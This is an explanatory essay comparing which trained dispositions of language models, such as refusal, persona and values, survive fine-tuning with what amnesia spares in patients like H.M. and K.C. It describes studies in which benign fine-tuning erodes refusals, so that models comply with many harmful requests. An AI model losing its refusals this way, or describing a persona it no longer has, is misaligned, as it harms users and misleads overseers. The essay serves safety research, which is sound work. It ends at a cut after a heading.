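# Which learned dispositions survive fine-tuning, compared with what amnesia spares

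## What it means for a disposition to survive fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that turn such a network into an assistant train it to refuse harmful requests, keep a certain character and act on certain values. These stable tendencies to respond in a certain way are called dispositions. Very often, somebody then fine-tunes the assistant, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as contracts, customer emails or school mathematics. Some dispositions remain after fine-tuning and others weaken.

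Researchers have begun to work out which learned dispositions survive fine-tuning. Amnesia may be a useful guide, because people with amnesia lose memories of particular events but tend to keep their skills and habits. Fine-tuning may likewise remove some of a network's learned tendencies and spare others, though perhaps the division is a different one.

### From raw text to a customer's assistant

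The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the training data and copies of the weights saved during training, so outsiders can follow their training stage by stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, including web pages and academic papers. The network starts from random weights and learns grammar, facts and the styles of many kinds of writers. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet an assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

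Olmo 3 next goes through midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in to prepare for later stages. It also trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to learn to handle long documents. The term "midtraining" has no settled meaning. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that some developers use it for long-document training and others for a pass over higher-quality data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a workable definition, which is any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and a longer run than fine-tuning. Some researchers also try to teach values through documents during midtraining, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026).

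Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Safety training, which is meant to make a model avoid harm, normally happens during post-training too. Developers include refusals among the example answers and harmful replies among the answers the model is trained to avoid.

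Post-training is shorter than the training before it. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the earlier stages, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. Post-training also changes the weights less. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured this change as ‖Δ‖/‖θ‖, the length of the change in the weights divided by the length of the weights at the start. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was a little over a third for each of two late stretches of base training, midtraining included. It was about 0.15 for supervised fine-tuning and roughly a thousandth or less for DPO and reinforcement learning.

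Those last small steps still change the model's output a great deal. For a small update Δ, the shift in next-token probabilities is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in each direction. Shiromani divided this quantity by its value for a random update of the same size and called the ratio leverage. Leverage was about 1 for the late stretches of base training, the same as for a random update. It was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning, between roughly 400 and 1,500 for reinforcement learning, and between 3,300 and 6,200 for the DPO stages of Olmo 3. Leverage covers every kind of change in output, so a high value could reflect a new prose style with the refusals intact. Even so, these results show that a small change to the weights doesn't guarantee that dispositions survive.

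It is harder to say how many weights change. Runwal and colleagues found that midtraining changed more than 90% of them and later reinforcement learning changed about 5%, whereas *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports changes to roughly 98% in every post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The models differ, and numerical precision can also affect the count. Storing weights in 16 bits rounds small changes away, and when Shiromani repeated one DPO stage of an older Olmo model, rounding left 48% of the weights identical to their starting values. The number of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence about which parts of a model safety training affected.

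In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulate a provider that fine-tunes a finished assistant on a customer's data. Their main recipe used 1,600 examples in 200 steps. The fine-tuning was benign, meaning that the data were ordinary and contained nothing harmful.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. The recipe instead used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 (their narrow dimension) together hold about 131,000. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method trains up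 to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and uses a third of the memory.

The fixed weights give limited protection. Removing BA restores the original assistant exactly, but the model in use runs on the sum of BA and the fixed weights. Cao and colleagues measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests a model helps with. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 0.7% before fine-tuning. Across three sets of general instructions, fine-tuning raised it to between 34% and 59% with LoRA, which left the weights set by safety training unchanged, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning.

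### Refusal, persona and values

A disposition is a consistent pattern of behavior, which is different from a piece of knowledge. A model may have the knowledge to spot an error in a spreadsheet formula but not mention it unless the user asks. A frank model consistently mentions such errors without being asked.

Refusal is the disposition to decline harmful requests. When Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, it replied, "I can't fulfill that request." Because a model can fail to help in several ways, the team had two other language models sort each answer into refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. The last category matters because a model that fine-tuning has reduced to gibberish fails to comply with harmful requests without refusing them.

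A persona is the character a model presents by default across conversations. For example, an assistant might be courteous and a little formal whether the subject is a recipe or a tax return. If a user has it play a pirate for an afternoon, it will return to its courteous, formal manner in the next conversation.

Values are what a model consistently favours when considerations conflict. Suppose a novelist asks for an opinion on a weak manuscript the night before she sends it out. A model that favours honesty over comfort tells her that the middle chapters are weak, and it is just as candid in other cases where the truth hurts. Researchers often measure values with forced choices. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), models pick a numbered option, and an agreement score near 0.5 means no strong preference between two groups. The study compares five sequences of training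 stages because, in any single sequence, the effect of the latest stage is mixed with what the model inherited from earlier ones. Every claim that a value "survived" faces the same difficulty, because a later stage may have taught the value again.

The categories overlap, since a model can refuse in character, but they are worth separating because customers want different things from them. A bank may fine-tune an assistant to replace its persona with a house style, while assuming that its refusals won't change.

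### Memories or habits

During safety training, a model sees many exchanges in which the right answer is a refusal. It might retain something tied to those exchanges, like a person's memory of an event. Or it might acquire a general way of responding that no longer depends on any of them, as a practised driver brakes without recalling their lessons. Amnesia impairs memory for events but tends to spare habits and skills, as studies of the patient H.M. showed. If models are similar, dispositions that resemble habits should survive further training better than those that resemble memories of events.

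The pattern of memory loss in amnesia may not carry over to fine-tuning, because amnesia typically follows an injury, whereas fine-tuning is itself a form of learning. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* likens a model's retrieval of stored records to human memory for experiences, and fine-tuning to the learning of both facts and skills. On that mapping, one procedure writes facts and skills into the same weights. Only experiments can settle whether a later round of training affects them differently.

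The answer matters in practice because people routinely fine-tune released models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known site for sharing them, hosts more than 2 million public models and finds that its users increasingly make fine-tuned versions and adapters. Figures for single model families are rougher. Constellation Research quotes the site's August 2026 count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own count as over 300,000. Both totals probably include compressed copies that nobody has trained further.

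OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

Models may also come to learn continually while in use, so their training would never end. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that new beliefs could then alter a model's effective values. For example, an agent might conclude that the word "people" covers some animals or some AI systems, and its commitment to treat people honestly would then extend to them. The disposition would survive with a changed scope, and a test that repeats the old questions could easily miss the change. The essay also argues that such learning would be hard to block, because an agent acquires useful beliefs in the same way.

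The puzzle about durability concerns safeguards lost by accident, as when a customer fine-tunes a model to be a better booking assistant and it loses some of its refusals. People can also strip safeguards deliberately by training a model on harmful material, but that is a problem of misuse.

### Three senses of "survive"

In the plainest sense, a disposition survives if the behaviour persists. Researchers test this by giving the model the same requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers. The result can depend heavily on the fine-tuning data. The Llama model in the study by Cao and colleagues responded to the bank-robbery request with a plan after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

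A disposition can also survive as information inside the model. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as harmfulness from the network's internal states. Cao and colleagues fitted probes to eight assistants before fine-tuning, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Keeping the probes unchanged tests whether the information is still arranged as it was, since a newly fitted probe might find it in a new arrangement. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

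That result is weaker for requests from unfamiliar sources, where the probes performed worse even before fine-tuning and kept a median of 84% of their original separation in versions with weakened refusal. A probe also shows only that information is available, and does not establish that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues cite work that could read harmfulness from base models before any safety training, so what survives may be an understanding of the request that came from pretraining. A model must recognise harmful requests to refuse them selectively, but recognising them falls well short of a disposition to refuse.

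Finally, the behaviour may be gone but return with little retraining. This needs a separate experiment, because a model may not relearn a behaviour quickly even when information about it can still be read from the model. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the surviving signal can help restore refusal.

A disposition can survive fine-tuning in one sense but not in another. In an invented example, a hotel chain fine-tunes an assistant on 2,000 booking conversations. The assistant refused 96 of 100 harmful test requests before the fine-tuning and refuses 40 afterwards, so much of the disposition has gone from its behaviour. A probe fitted before the fine-tuning still marks 99 of the 100 requests as harmful, so the assistant still carries the information that they are harmful. Engineers then train the assistant on 30 refusals, none of them on a subject from the test, and it refuses 93 of the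 test requests.

Any model might learn to refuse as fast as the assistant did, so the engineers build a comparison model with the same history, including the booking conversations, but without the safety training. They train it on the same 30 refusals. If it then refuses only 35 of the 100 requests, the assistant's quick recovery is partly due to its earlier safety training. If it also refuses 93, the 30 examples alone explain the recovery, and the assistant has failed the retraining test despite passing the probe test. In either case, until someone retrains it, the hotel's assistant fails to refuse 60 in 100 harmful requests, up from 4.

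## What amnesia takes and what it spares

In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old whose epilepsy had become so severe that he could no longer work. Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, including much of the hippocampus, whose role in memory nobody yet understood. The operation made the seizures far less frequent, but it left Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, almost unable to form lasting new memories.

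*Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes H.M.'s life 14 years after his operation. He did not recognise neighbours and family friends whom he had met since 1953, and he could only guess the date. One morning in 1966 he visited his mother in hospital, and his father packed his clothes for a trip to Boston. On the journey H.M. felt uneasy and thought something might be wrong with one of his parents, but couldn't say which. By the next day the worry had gone. When the researchers asked who had packed his suitcase, he answered, "It must have been my mother. She always does these things."

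H.M.'s intelligence did not suffer. He scored 104 on an IQ test shortly before the operation and 118 on another form of the test nine years later, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures. But he scored 64 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He could still repeat six digits straight after hearing them and recall his schooldays and early jobs. According to Squire and Wixted (2011), this case gave rise to the principle that memory is a distinct function of the brain, which an injury can damage while leaving perception and intellect intact.

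H.M.'s main problem was anterograde amnesia, a failure to form new memories. He also had retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the injury, but it seemed to cover mainly the year or two before his operation. Older memories often survive better in other patients too. A fine-tuned model can still learn but may lose something it learned earlier, so its closest human counterpart would be a patient with retrograde amnesia. H.M.'s case is still useful because he remained capable of some kinds of learning after losing others.

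### Learning without remembering the lessons

H.M. failed at tasks that other people learn quickly. In one, he had to find a hidden route across a board of metal bolts, choosing a direction at 28 points and hearing a click after each mistake. People of similar age and intelligence mastered the route in fewer than 25 trials, but H.M. made no progress in 215. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reviews an experiment in which researchers tried to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy participants learned them in 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had not learned a single word when the researchers stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335.

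Brenda Milner had found an exception seven years after the operation. She asked H.M. to trace a star in the narrow space between two outlines while he saw his hand and pencil only in a mirror. The reversal makes almost everyone clumsy at first, and H.M. crossed the lines about 30 times on his first attempt. He made around 20 errors on the second attempt and five or six on the tenth. He improved further on the second day and made almost no errors on the third, though each day he had no memory of having seen the task before.

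Amnesia also spares skills other than hand movements. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had amnesic patients practise reading words in mirror-reversed print. The patients improved at the normal rate and kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire called this spared kind of knowledge "knowing how" and the impaired kind "knowing that".

H.M. was only one patient, and his injury was less clear-cut than early accounts assumed. A study of his brain after his death found that about half of the hippocampal tissue had survived and that he also had a small lesion in the frontal lobe. Group studies are therefore a better basis for general claims about amnesia. *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia* (Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) compared 28 amnesic patients with 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, a task in which the participant tries to keep a stylus on a moving target.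 Fifteen of the patients had damage to the inner temporal lobe and 13 had damage to the basal forebrain, near the front of the brain's underside. All 28 learned the task normally.

The same team followed a patient called Boswell, who had damage in both regions and in the outer temporal lobes. He had one of the worst impairments on record for learning facts and events of any type. Two years after he learned rotor pursuit, he had retained the skill as well as healthy people had. That result bears more directly on durability than H.M.'s three days of drawing, because it shows that a skill can last for years in a person who is unlikely to remember learning it.

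Psychologists now distinguish declarative memory, which holds facts and events that a person can usually report, from procedural memory, which holds skills and habits that a person shows by performing them. Procedural memory is one of a larger group of non-declarative abilities, including priming, in which an earlier encounter with something makes it easier to recognise later, and simple conditioning. *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from December 2025, still divides long-term memory into declarative and non-declarative systems.

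Amnesia does not spare every non-declarative ability in full. Milner and her colleagues showed H.M. sketchy drawings of objects, followed by more and more complete versions until he could name them. An hour later he repeated the test, with no memory of the first attempt, and made 48% fewer errors. Healthy men of his age made 78% fewer on average. The healthy men may have had an advantage unrelated to perception, since they could remember the objects' names and use them as guesses. Most memory tasks allow some help of this kind, so it is hard to tell from one task how much a patient has kept.

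### Why one spared skill proves little

Amnesia may spare a skill simply because it is easier, so a spared skill does not prove that there are two kinds of memory. Suppose that memory were a single system and that H.M.'s operation had left it working at a third of its strength. If mirror drawing needed less than a third and learning new words needed nearly all of it, he would draw normally and learn no words, which is what happened.

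Researchers can answer this objection by finding a patient with the opposite pattern. The two cases together are called a double dissociation. If one injury impairs task A and spares task B, and another impairs B and spares A, the results can't be explained simply by one task being easier than the other.

Milner and her colleagues compared H.M. with K.M., a patient who had had the front part of both frontal lobes surgically removed. Both men sorted cards by colour, shape or number, under a rule that changed without warning. K.M. kept sorting by the old rule long after it had stopped working. H.M. rarely did so, and the researchers suggest that amnesia may have helped him, because he quickly forgot a rule once it failed. The men also looked at photographs of 12 faces and, 90 seconds later, tried to pick them out of a set of 25. K.M. made one mistake, but H.M. did badly. When he later repeated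 the test with a distracting task during the delay, he did no better than chance.

That comparison separates memory from flexible sorting, but a guide to fine-tuning would need one that separates two kinds of memory. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, looked for a double dissociation within memory by comparing amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease but no dementia. Parkinson's disease disrupts the neostriatum, which consists of two structures deep in the brain, the caudate nucleus and the putamen.

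Both groups practised predicting which of two outcomes would follow a combination of cues. In the usual version of the task, the cues are cards with geometric shapes and the outcomes are rain and sunshine. A card might be followed by rain three times in four, so even the best choice is sometimes wrong. Remembering a single trial therefore helps little, and learners do better by gradually developing a tendency to choose rain when that card appears.

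The amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered very little of the training session. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but failed to learn the task. Knowlton and her colleagues concluded that the two disorders damage separate systems that normally work in parallel, and that the neostriatum matters for acquiring "nonmotor dispositions and tendencies that depend on new associations". The study is about as close as classic amnesia research comes to dispositions like refusal, which involve choosing a response and require no bodily skill.

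Later work complicates the result. Shohamy (2009) points out that amnesic patients kept up with healthy people early in training on this kind of task but fell behind later, so declarative memory probably contributes once learners have seen enough trials to notice patterns. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price raises a more serious problem. Healthy older adults and patients with Parkinson's disease both did poorly on the weather task, and her results suggest that people solve it through deliberate reasoning. On a second task, which required combining several features without an easy verbal rule, only the patients did poorly. The second task may therefore be a better measure of habit learning than the weather task.

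Non-declarative memory does not seem to be a single thing either. In *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996) tested patients with Huntington's, another disease of the neostriatum, on two tasks that amnesic patients perform normally. One was a weather-type task, in which people learn to predict outcomes, and the other was learning to recognise letter strings that follow hidden rules. The Huntington's patients were impaired at predicting outcomes but normal with the letter strings. A prediction that "habits survive" is therefore too coarse even for people, since a disease can impair one ability that amnesia spares and leave another intact.

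The evidence still supports the modest claim that amnesia spares some kinds of learning. Amnesic patients learn normally on rotor pursuit, mirror reading and the early stages of probabilistic prediction, and other diseases produce the reverse pattern on at least some of these tasks. Some amnesic patients can even learn which choices tend to pay off. *Emotion-based learning* reviews the case of S.L., who became profoundly amnesic after a stroke and played a card game with complicated patterns of gains and losses once a week for three weeks. He did as well as healthy players each week, although he recalled nothing of the earlier sessions and did not recognise the examiner. Other amnesic patients have failed to learn the same game, so his success may be unusual.

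### How habits differ from facts

A person can learn a fact from hearing it once. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* describes declarative memory as quick to learn and flexible enough to apply in new situations. Non-declarative learning is slow and shows only as a change in behaviour. *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions* adds that this kind of learning picks out what a series of events has in common, and that the result is used again in situations similar to the one in which it formed.

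Refusal training fits parts of this description, since the common feature of its many examples is that the request is harmful. If a model acquires something like a habit from them, then by this comparison the habit should be durable but might fail in unfamiliar settings. A test that repeats familiar requests after fine-tuning could therefore overstate how well refusal has survived.

H.M.'s learning was durable but narrow. In 1966 the researchers covered most of the bolt maze, leaving a path with only eight choice points, and he still made little progress in 125 trials. They shortened the path again, and after 155 trials he could complete it three times in a row without error. He relearned it much faster on later days, even after a six-day gap. But when the researchers returned him to the eight-point maze, which began at the same place, he made no more progress than before.

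A patient known as E.P. is a clearer example, because he learned factual material. He had extensive damage to the inner temporal lobes and no detectable memory for events. In one experiment that Duff and her colleagues review, amnesic patients studied 40 three-word sentences, such as "MEDICINE cured HICCUP", and then tried to supply the last word. The patients as a group improved from 0% to 19% correct, although E.P. learned nothing in this experiment, and healthy participants exceeded 75%.

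Peter Bayley and Larry Squire later gave E.P. many more sessions, spread over 12 weeks. He learned some sentences, but needed 48 trials to reach a level healthy people reached in four. He was no more confident about his correct answers than about his wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the middle word of a sentence with a synonym, he could no longer give the answer. A healthy person who knows that medicine cured a hiccup also knows that it relieved one, but E.P. seems to have learned a response to particular words.

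His case shows that different kinds of memory can hold the same content. Most people learn such sentences as facts, but E.P. learned them the way people learn habits. Models could likewise differ in how they learn an instruction such as "do not help people make weapons". One might learn it as a principle that it can apply to new cases, while another might learn a set of responses to certain phrasings. Both would pass a test that used those phrasings, but rewording the questions, as Bayley and Squire did, would help to tell them apart.

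Rigidity may depend partly on the training. Duff and her colleagues report that what amnesic patients learn is often inflexible unless the teacher varies the lessons. Rewording the sentences during training might therefore have helped E.P. recognise them in a new form, but nobody tried this in the experiment. The comparison suggests varying the wording and setting of refusals in safety training. This would make the behaviour broader, but may not make it last longer.

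### Could a single system explain the pattern?

Some psychologists doubt that explaining amnesia requires two memory systems. One proposal is that amnesia alters the learning rate of a single system, meaning how much each experience changes a person's expectations. These doubts are especially relevant to language models, which store facts and skills in the same weights and update both by the same procedure.

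A simple model illustrates the idea. A learner predicts whether a square will appear on the left or right of a screen. Let W be the strength of the learner's expectation that it will appear on the right. After each trial the learner changes W to W + R(S − W), where R is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and S is 1 if the square appeared on the right and 0 if it appeared on the left. The kth most recent trial then has a weight of R(1 − R)ᵏ⁻¹ in the current expectation. If R is 0.8, the latest trial has a weight of 0.8 and the third most recent has a weight of about 0.03. If R is 0.05, the two weights are 0.05 and about 0.045, so the expectation averages over many trials.

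A very low learning rate could produce something like H.M.'s symptoms. A single event would hardly change anything, so he would fail to remember a hospital visit, but hundreds of small changes could still add up to a skill. A learning rate that was too high could instead impair performance on the weather task, because the learner would overreact to each misleading outcome. In principle, a single system with its rate set too low in one disease and too high in another could produce a double dissociation. Knowlton's results are strong evidence against the explanation that the tasks differ only in difficulty, but weaker evidence against this kind of account.

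*Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* (Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari, 2012) tested the learning-rate idea on J.C., a 42-year-old man who had been severely amnesic since an aneurysm at age 20. A brain scan showed damage only in the area of the hippocampus. On a standard memory test, his immediate recall was normal and his delayed recall was zero. J.C. predicted the position of a square 300 times a day on 18 separate days, and 50 healthy people did the same task once. The sequence was random, but people still develop expectations from what they have just seen, so the study measured how strongly earlier positions influenced each prediction.

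J.C. relied more than the healthy group on the latest trials and less on distant ones, the opposite of what we would expect if amnesia lowered the learning rate. The correlation between his predictions and the position of the square one or two trials earlier averaged 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the healthy group. For trials four to ten steps back, the averages were −0.01 for J.C. and 0.01 for the healthy group. The researchers then fitted the model above, with an added term for the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that the other side is "due", and estimated a learning rate of 0.80 for J.C. and 0.63 for the healthy group.

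The finding counts against the claim that amnesia slows all learning. It supports a version of the single-system idea in which amnesia shortens memory by giving too much weight to the latest events. But the statistical test compared 18 sessions from one patient, J.C., with one session from each of 50 other people, so it can show that he differs from them but not that amnesic patients in general do. The sequence was also random, so no learning rate gives better predictions than any other. Healthy people may lower their learning rate when events look random, and J.C. may have been less able to adjust his.

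Dienes and his colleagues cite studies of eye-blink conditioning, in which people learn to blink at a signal that precedes a puff of air. Amnesic patients learn at the usual speed when the signal continues until the puff, but may learn more slowly when there is a gap between the two. It is hard to explain both results with a single fixed learning rate for amnesia, whether high or low. The researchers do not claim that amnesia always raises the learning rate or that one system explains human learning.

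Other evidence makes the distinction between the systems less sharp but does not eliminate it. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* (2024) reviews studies in which damage to the inner temporal lobe impaired the unconscious learning of sequences where a person can predict the next item only from a combination of earlier ones. The hippocampus may therefore matter whenever learning depends on relations between several items, whether or not the learner is aware of them. If so, "conscious" and "unconscious" would be poor labels for what amnesia takes and spares.

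The single-system debate also applies to networks. Two behaviours that share the same weights and learning rule could still differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, because one came from many consistent examples and the other from a few. Finding that fine-tuning removes one disposition and spares another would therefore not show that the model has separate memory systems.

### Skills that depend on facts

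Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, accept the results with H.M. but reject the usual conclusion. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror-drawing task, used them during the session, and then forgot them. He kept his greater precision in carrying out an action he was told to perform, which Stanley and Krakauer call motor acuity. A skill in the ordinary sense, such as playing tennis, also requires knowing which action to choose and how to begin it, so a player who needed a daily reminder of what a racket is for would not count as skilled.

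Stanley and Krakauer support the argument with an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose shapes did not reveal their purpose. The patients got better at handling the tools over several days, but only because the researchers explained the tools again each day. Healthy people could also remember which grip or posture had worked best and build on it. Stanley and Krakauer therefore expect healthy people to outperform the patients after long practice, even if the patients' movements become just as precise.

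The distinction is sound, although H.M. did retain a few instructions. Some sensory tests required him to close his eyes, and in a later test that day he once did so without being told. While he was learning a maze by touch, researchers asked him at the start of each session what the stylus was for. Before trial 81 he said it was for writing, but before trial 91 he said it was "to trace the right route, making the fewest mistakes". Even this kind of knowledge could build up slowly, but he was still far from managing without the researchers' help. Stanley and Krakauer's objection therefore supports a narrower claim, that amnesia spares the improvement of an action better than it spares the knowledge of when and why to perform it.

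Refusal seems to require both recognizing a harmful request and tending to decline it. If fine-tuning followed the pattern of amnesia, the tendency to decline would survive and the recognition would fade. Cao and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the assistants they fine-tuned. Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests after refusals had weakened. The patients with Parkinson's disease might be a closer human comparison, because they remembered their training but did not form the tendency it was meant to teach. That comparison is still loose, since the assistants had already acquired the disposition before losing much of it.

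Lonni Sue Johnson, known in the research as L.S.J., is closer to a fine-tuned model in one respect, because she lost knowledge she already had. She was an artist who had drawn six covers for *The New Yorker*, an amateur viola player and a pilot who had made more than 400 flights. In 2007 viral encephalitis destroyed her hippocampus and caused other severe damage. She could no longer recall her wedding day. Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014) found in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* that her losses extended well beyond events in her own life. She did poorly even on questions about subjects she had once known well, such as which artist had painted a famous work.

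In a follow-up study, the same researchers and Zoe Ovans tested Johnson's knowledge of how to do things. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* (2016) describes four spoken tests of about 80 questions each, on art, music, flying and driving. The questions included how to remove excess paint from a watercolour and how to touch a string to produce a harmonic. Johnson scored nearly as high as experts in art and driving. In music and flying she scored below the experts but well above people with no experience. She could explain how to keep a plane from stalling, although she could not describe any trip she had taken.

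This knowledge is declarative by any ordinary test, since she put it into words. Yet it survived when other facts from the same fields did not. Continued practice probably does not explain this, because she had not painted in watercolour, flown or driven since her illness. But she may have used the practical facts more often than the others before 2007, and so learned them more thoroughly. Matching the difficulty of questions about technique and questions about famous painters exactly is also hard. The researchers could not fully separate these explanations with only one patient, whose brain damage was widespread.

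Her case suggests that facts may last better when they have guided what a person does. An assistant might likewise forget who wrote its safety policy or when, but keep the knowledge it used in turning down requests, such as how to recognise a dangerous request and what safe help to offer. Researchers could test this by asking about both kinds of fact before and after fine-tuning, provided the model had learned both equally well at the start.

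## Character and moral judgement in people with amnesia

People's characters and values form over years of experience, and severe amnesia can remove every memory of those years. If character depended on those memories, patients who lost them should change in character, or at least no longer know what they are like. Self-knowledge is easier to test than a change in character, so much of the research concerns what patients know about themselves.

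A woman asked whether she is kind might recall times when she behaved kindly or unkindly and work out an answer, or she might rely on a summary she formed long ago. Healthy people have both the memories and the summary, so it is hard to tell which they use. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) argue in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* that amnesic patients can help show which, because they have to answer without the memories.

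### Knowing one's own character

W.J. was an 18-year-old student who fell and hit her head early in her second term at college. Five days later she could not recall any event from the previous six or seven months, including her whole first term, though she knew which classes she had taken and the names of her friends and teachers. In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) asked her to rate how well each of 80 adjectives had described her since she came to college, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "definitely". Her boyfriend rated her on the same list. Four weeks later, when her memories of the term had returned, W.J. rated herself again, and her new ratings agreed with her first ones.

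She might have based her first ratings on memories from school, many of which she still had. But when the researchers also asked her to rate herself as she had been at school, those ratings correlated only weakly with her ratings for college (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016, *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*).

W.J.'s memories came back, so her brain must still have stored them, and they may have influenced her answers without her noticing. In *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, Klein (2013) answers a similar objection with experiments on healthy people. If judging whether a trait describes them activates people's memories of relevant behaviour, even unconsciously, they should then recall such behaviour faster. In more than a dozen studies they generally did not, except in situations where his theory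 predicted it. Klein accepts that unconscious memories might still help to form the trait summaries.

A 78-year-old man called D.B. had much more severe memory loss, and it was permanent. His heart had stopped during a game of basketball, starving his brain of oxygen, and afterwards he could not recall anything he had ever done. He had also lost some knowledge of facts. Klein (2014) reports in *Sameness and the self* that D.B. could not give his birth year or name any childhood friend, and that he claimed the British had discovered America in 1812.

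D.B. had kept his knowledge of his own traits. Klein's team had expected him to have trouble describing himself, because they believed that people store summaries of their traits in semantic memory. He rated himself twice on a list of traits, and his daughter, who lived with him, also rated him. His two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.69, and his ratings and hers had a correlation of 0.64. Healthy people of his age did no better. But he had lost similar knowledge about his daughter, since his ratings of her did not correlate significantly with her ratings of herself.

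K.C. is the most informative of the three patients because his character changed. A head injury in a motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and damaged several other regions, including the amygdala, which is important for emotion. He could no longer recall any event from his life. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes him as polite and friendly but rather tranquil and reserved. He and others said he had been an extroverted thrill-seeker before the accident.

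The psychologist Endel Tulving twice asked K.C. to judge which adjectives on a list described him. K.C. gave the same answer both times for 78% of them, and his answers agreed with his mother's for 73%. His mother also described what he had been like before his accident in 1981, and his self-ratings matched her account of his present character, not his former one. He therefore knew about a character he had acquired after the accident, even though he could not remember events from which to work it out.

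Tulving concluded that K.C. had updated his general knowledge of himself, much as he might learn any other fact. Juskenaite and colleagues propose that he may not have needed stored knowledge. A person asked about their character can imagine a situation, notice how they feel inclined to act and answer accordingly. If K.C. imagined a noisy party and felt like sitting quietly in a corner, he could call himself reserved without ever having learned that he was. The same method would explain why D.B. could describe himself but not his daughter, since he had no access to her inclinations. To test the idea, researchers would need to question a patient after a change of personality but before the patient had time to learn about it. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

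Other patients have failed to notice changes in themselves. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, rated her own character in a way that matched what her relatives said she used to be like, but conflicted with how her daughter and a caregiver saw her at the time. Seven people with severe amnesia from temporal-lobe damage rated themselves consistently over a year, but their ratings were also closer to their caregivers' descriptions of them before the injury than to descriptions of them after it. A fine-tuned model might likewise describe a persona it no longer has, so researchers need to check its behaviour as well as its descriptions of itself.

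All these ratings measure what patients know about their characters, so they don't show whether those characters survived. K.C. could describe himself accurately even though he was no longer an extroverted thrill-seeker. His lesions were so widespread that they may have altered his temperament directly, so his case does not show that losing memories changes a person.

### Manners and temperament

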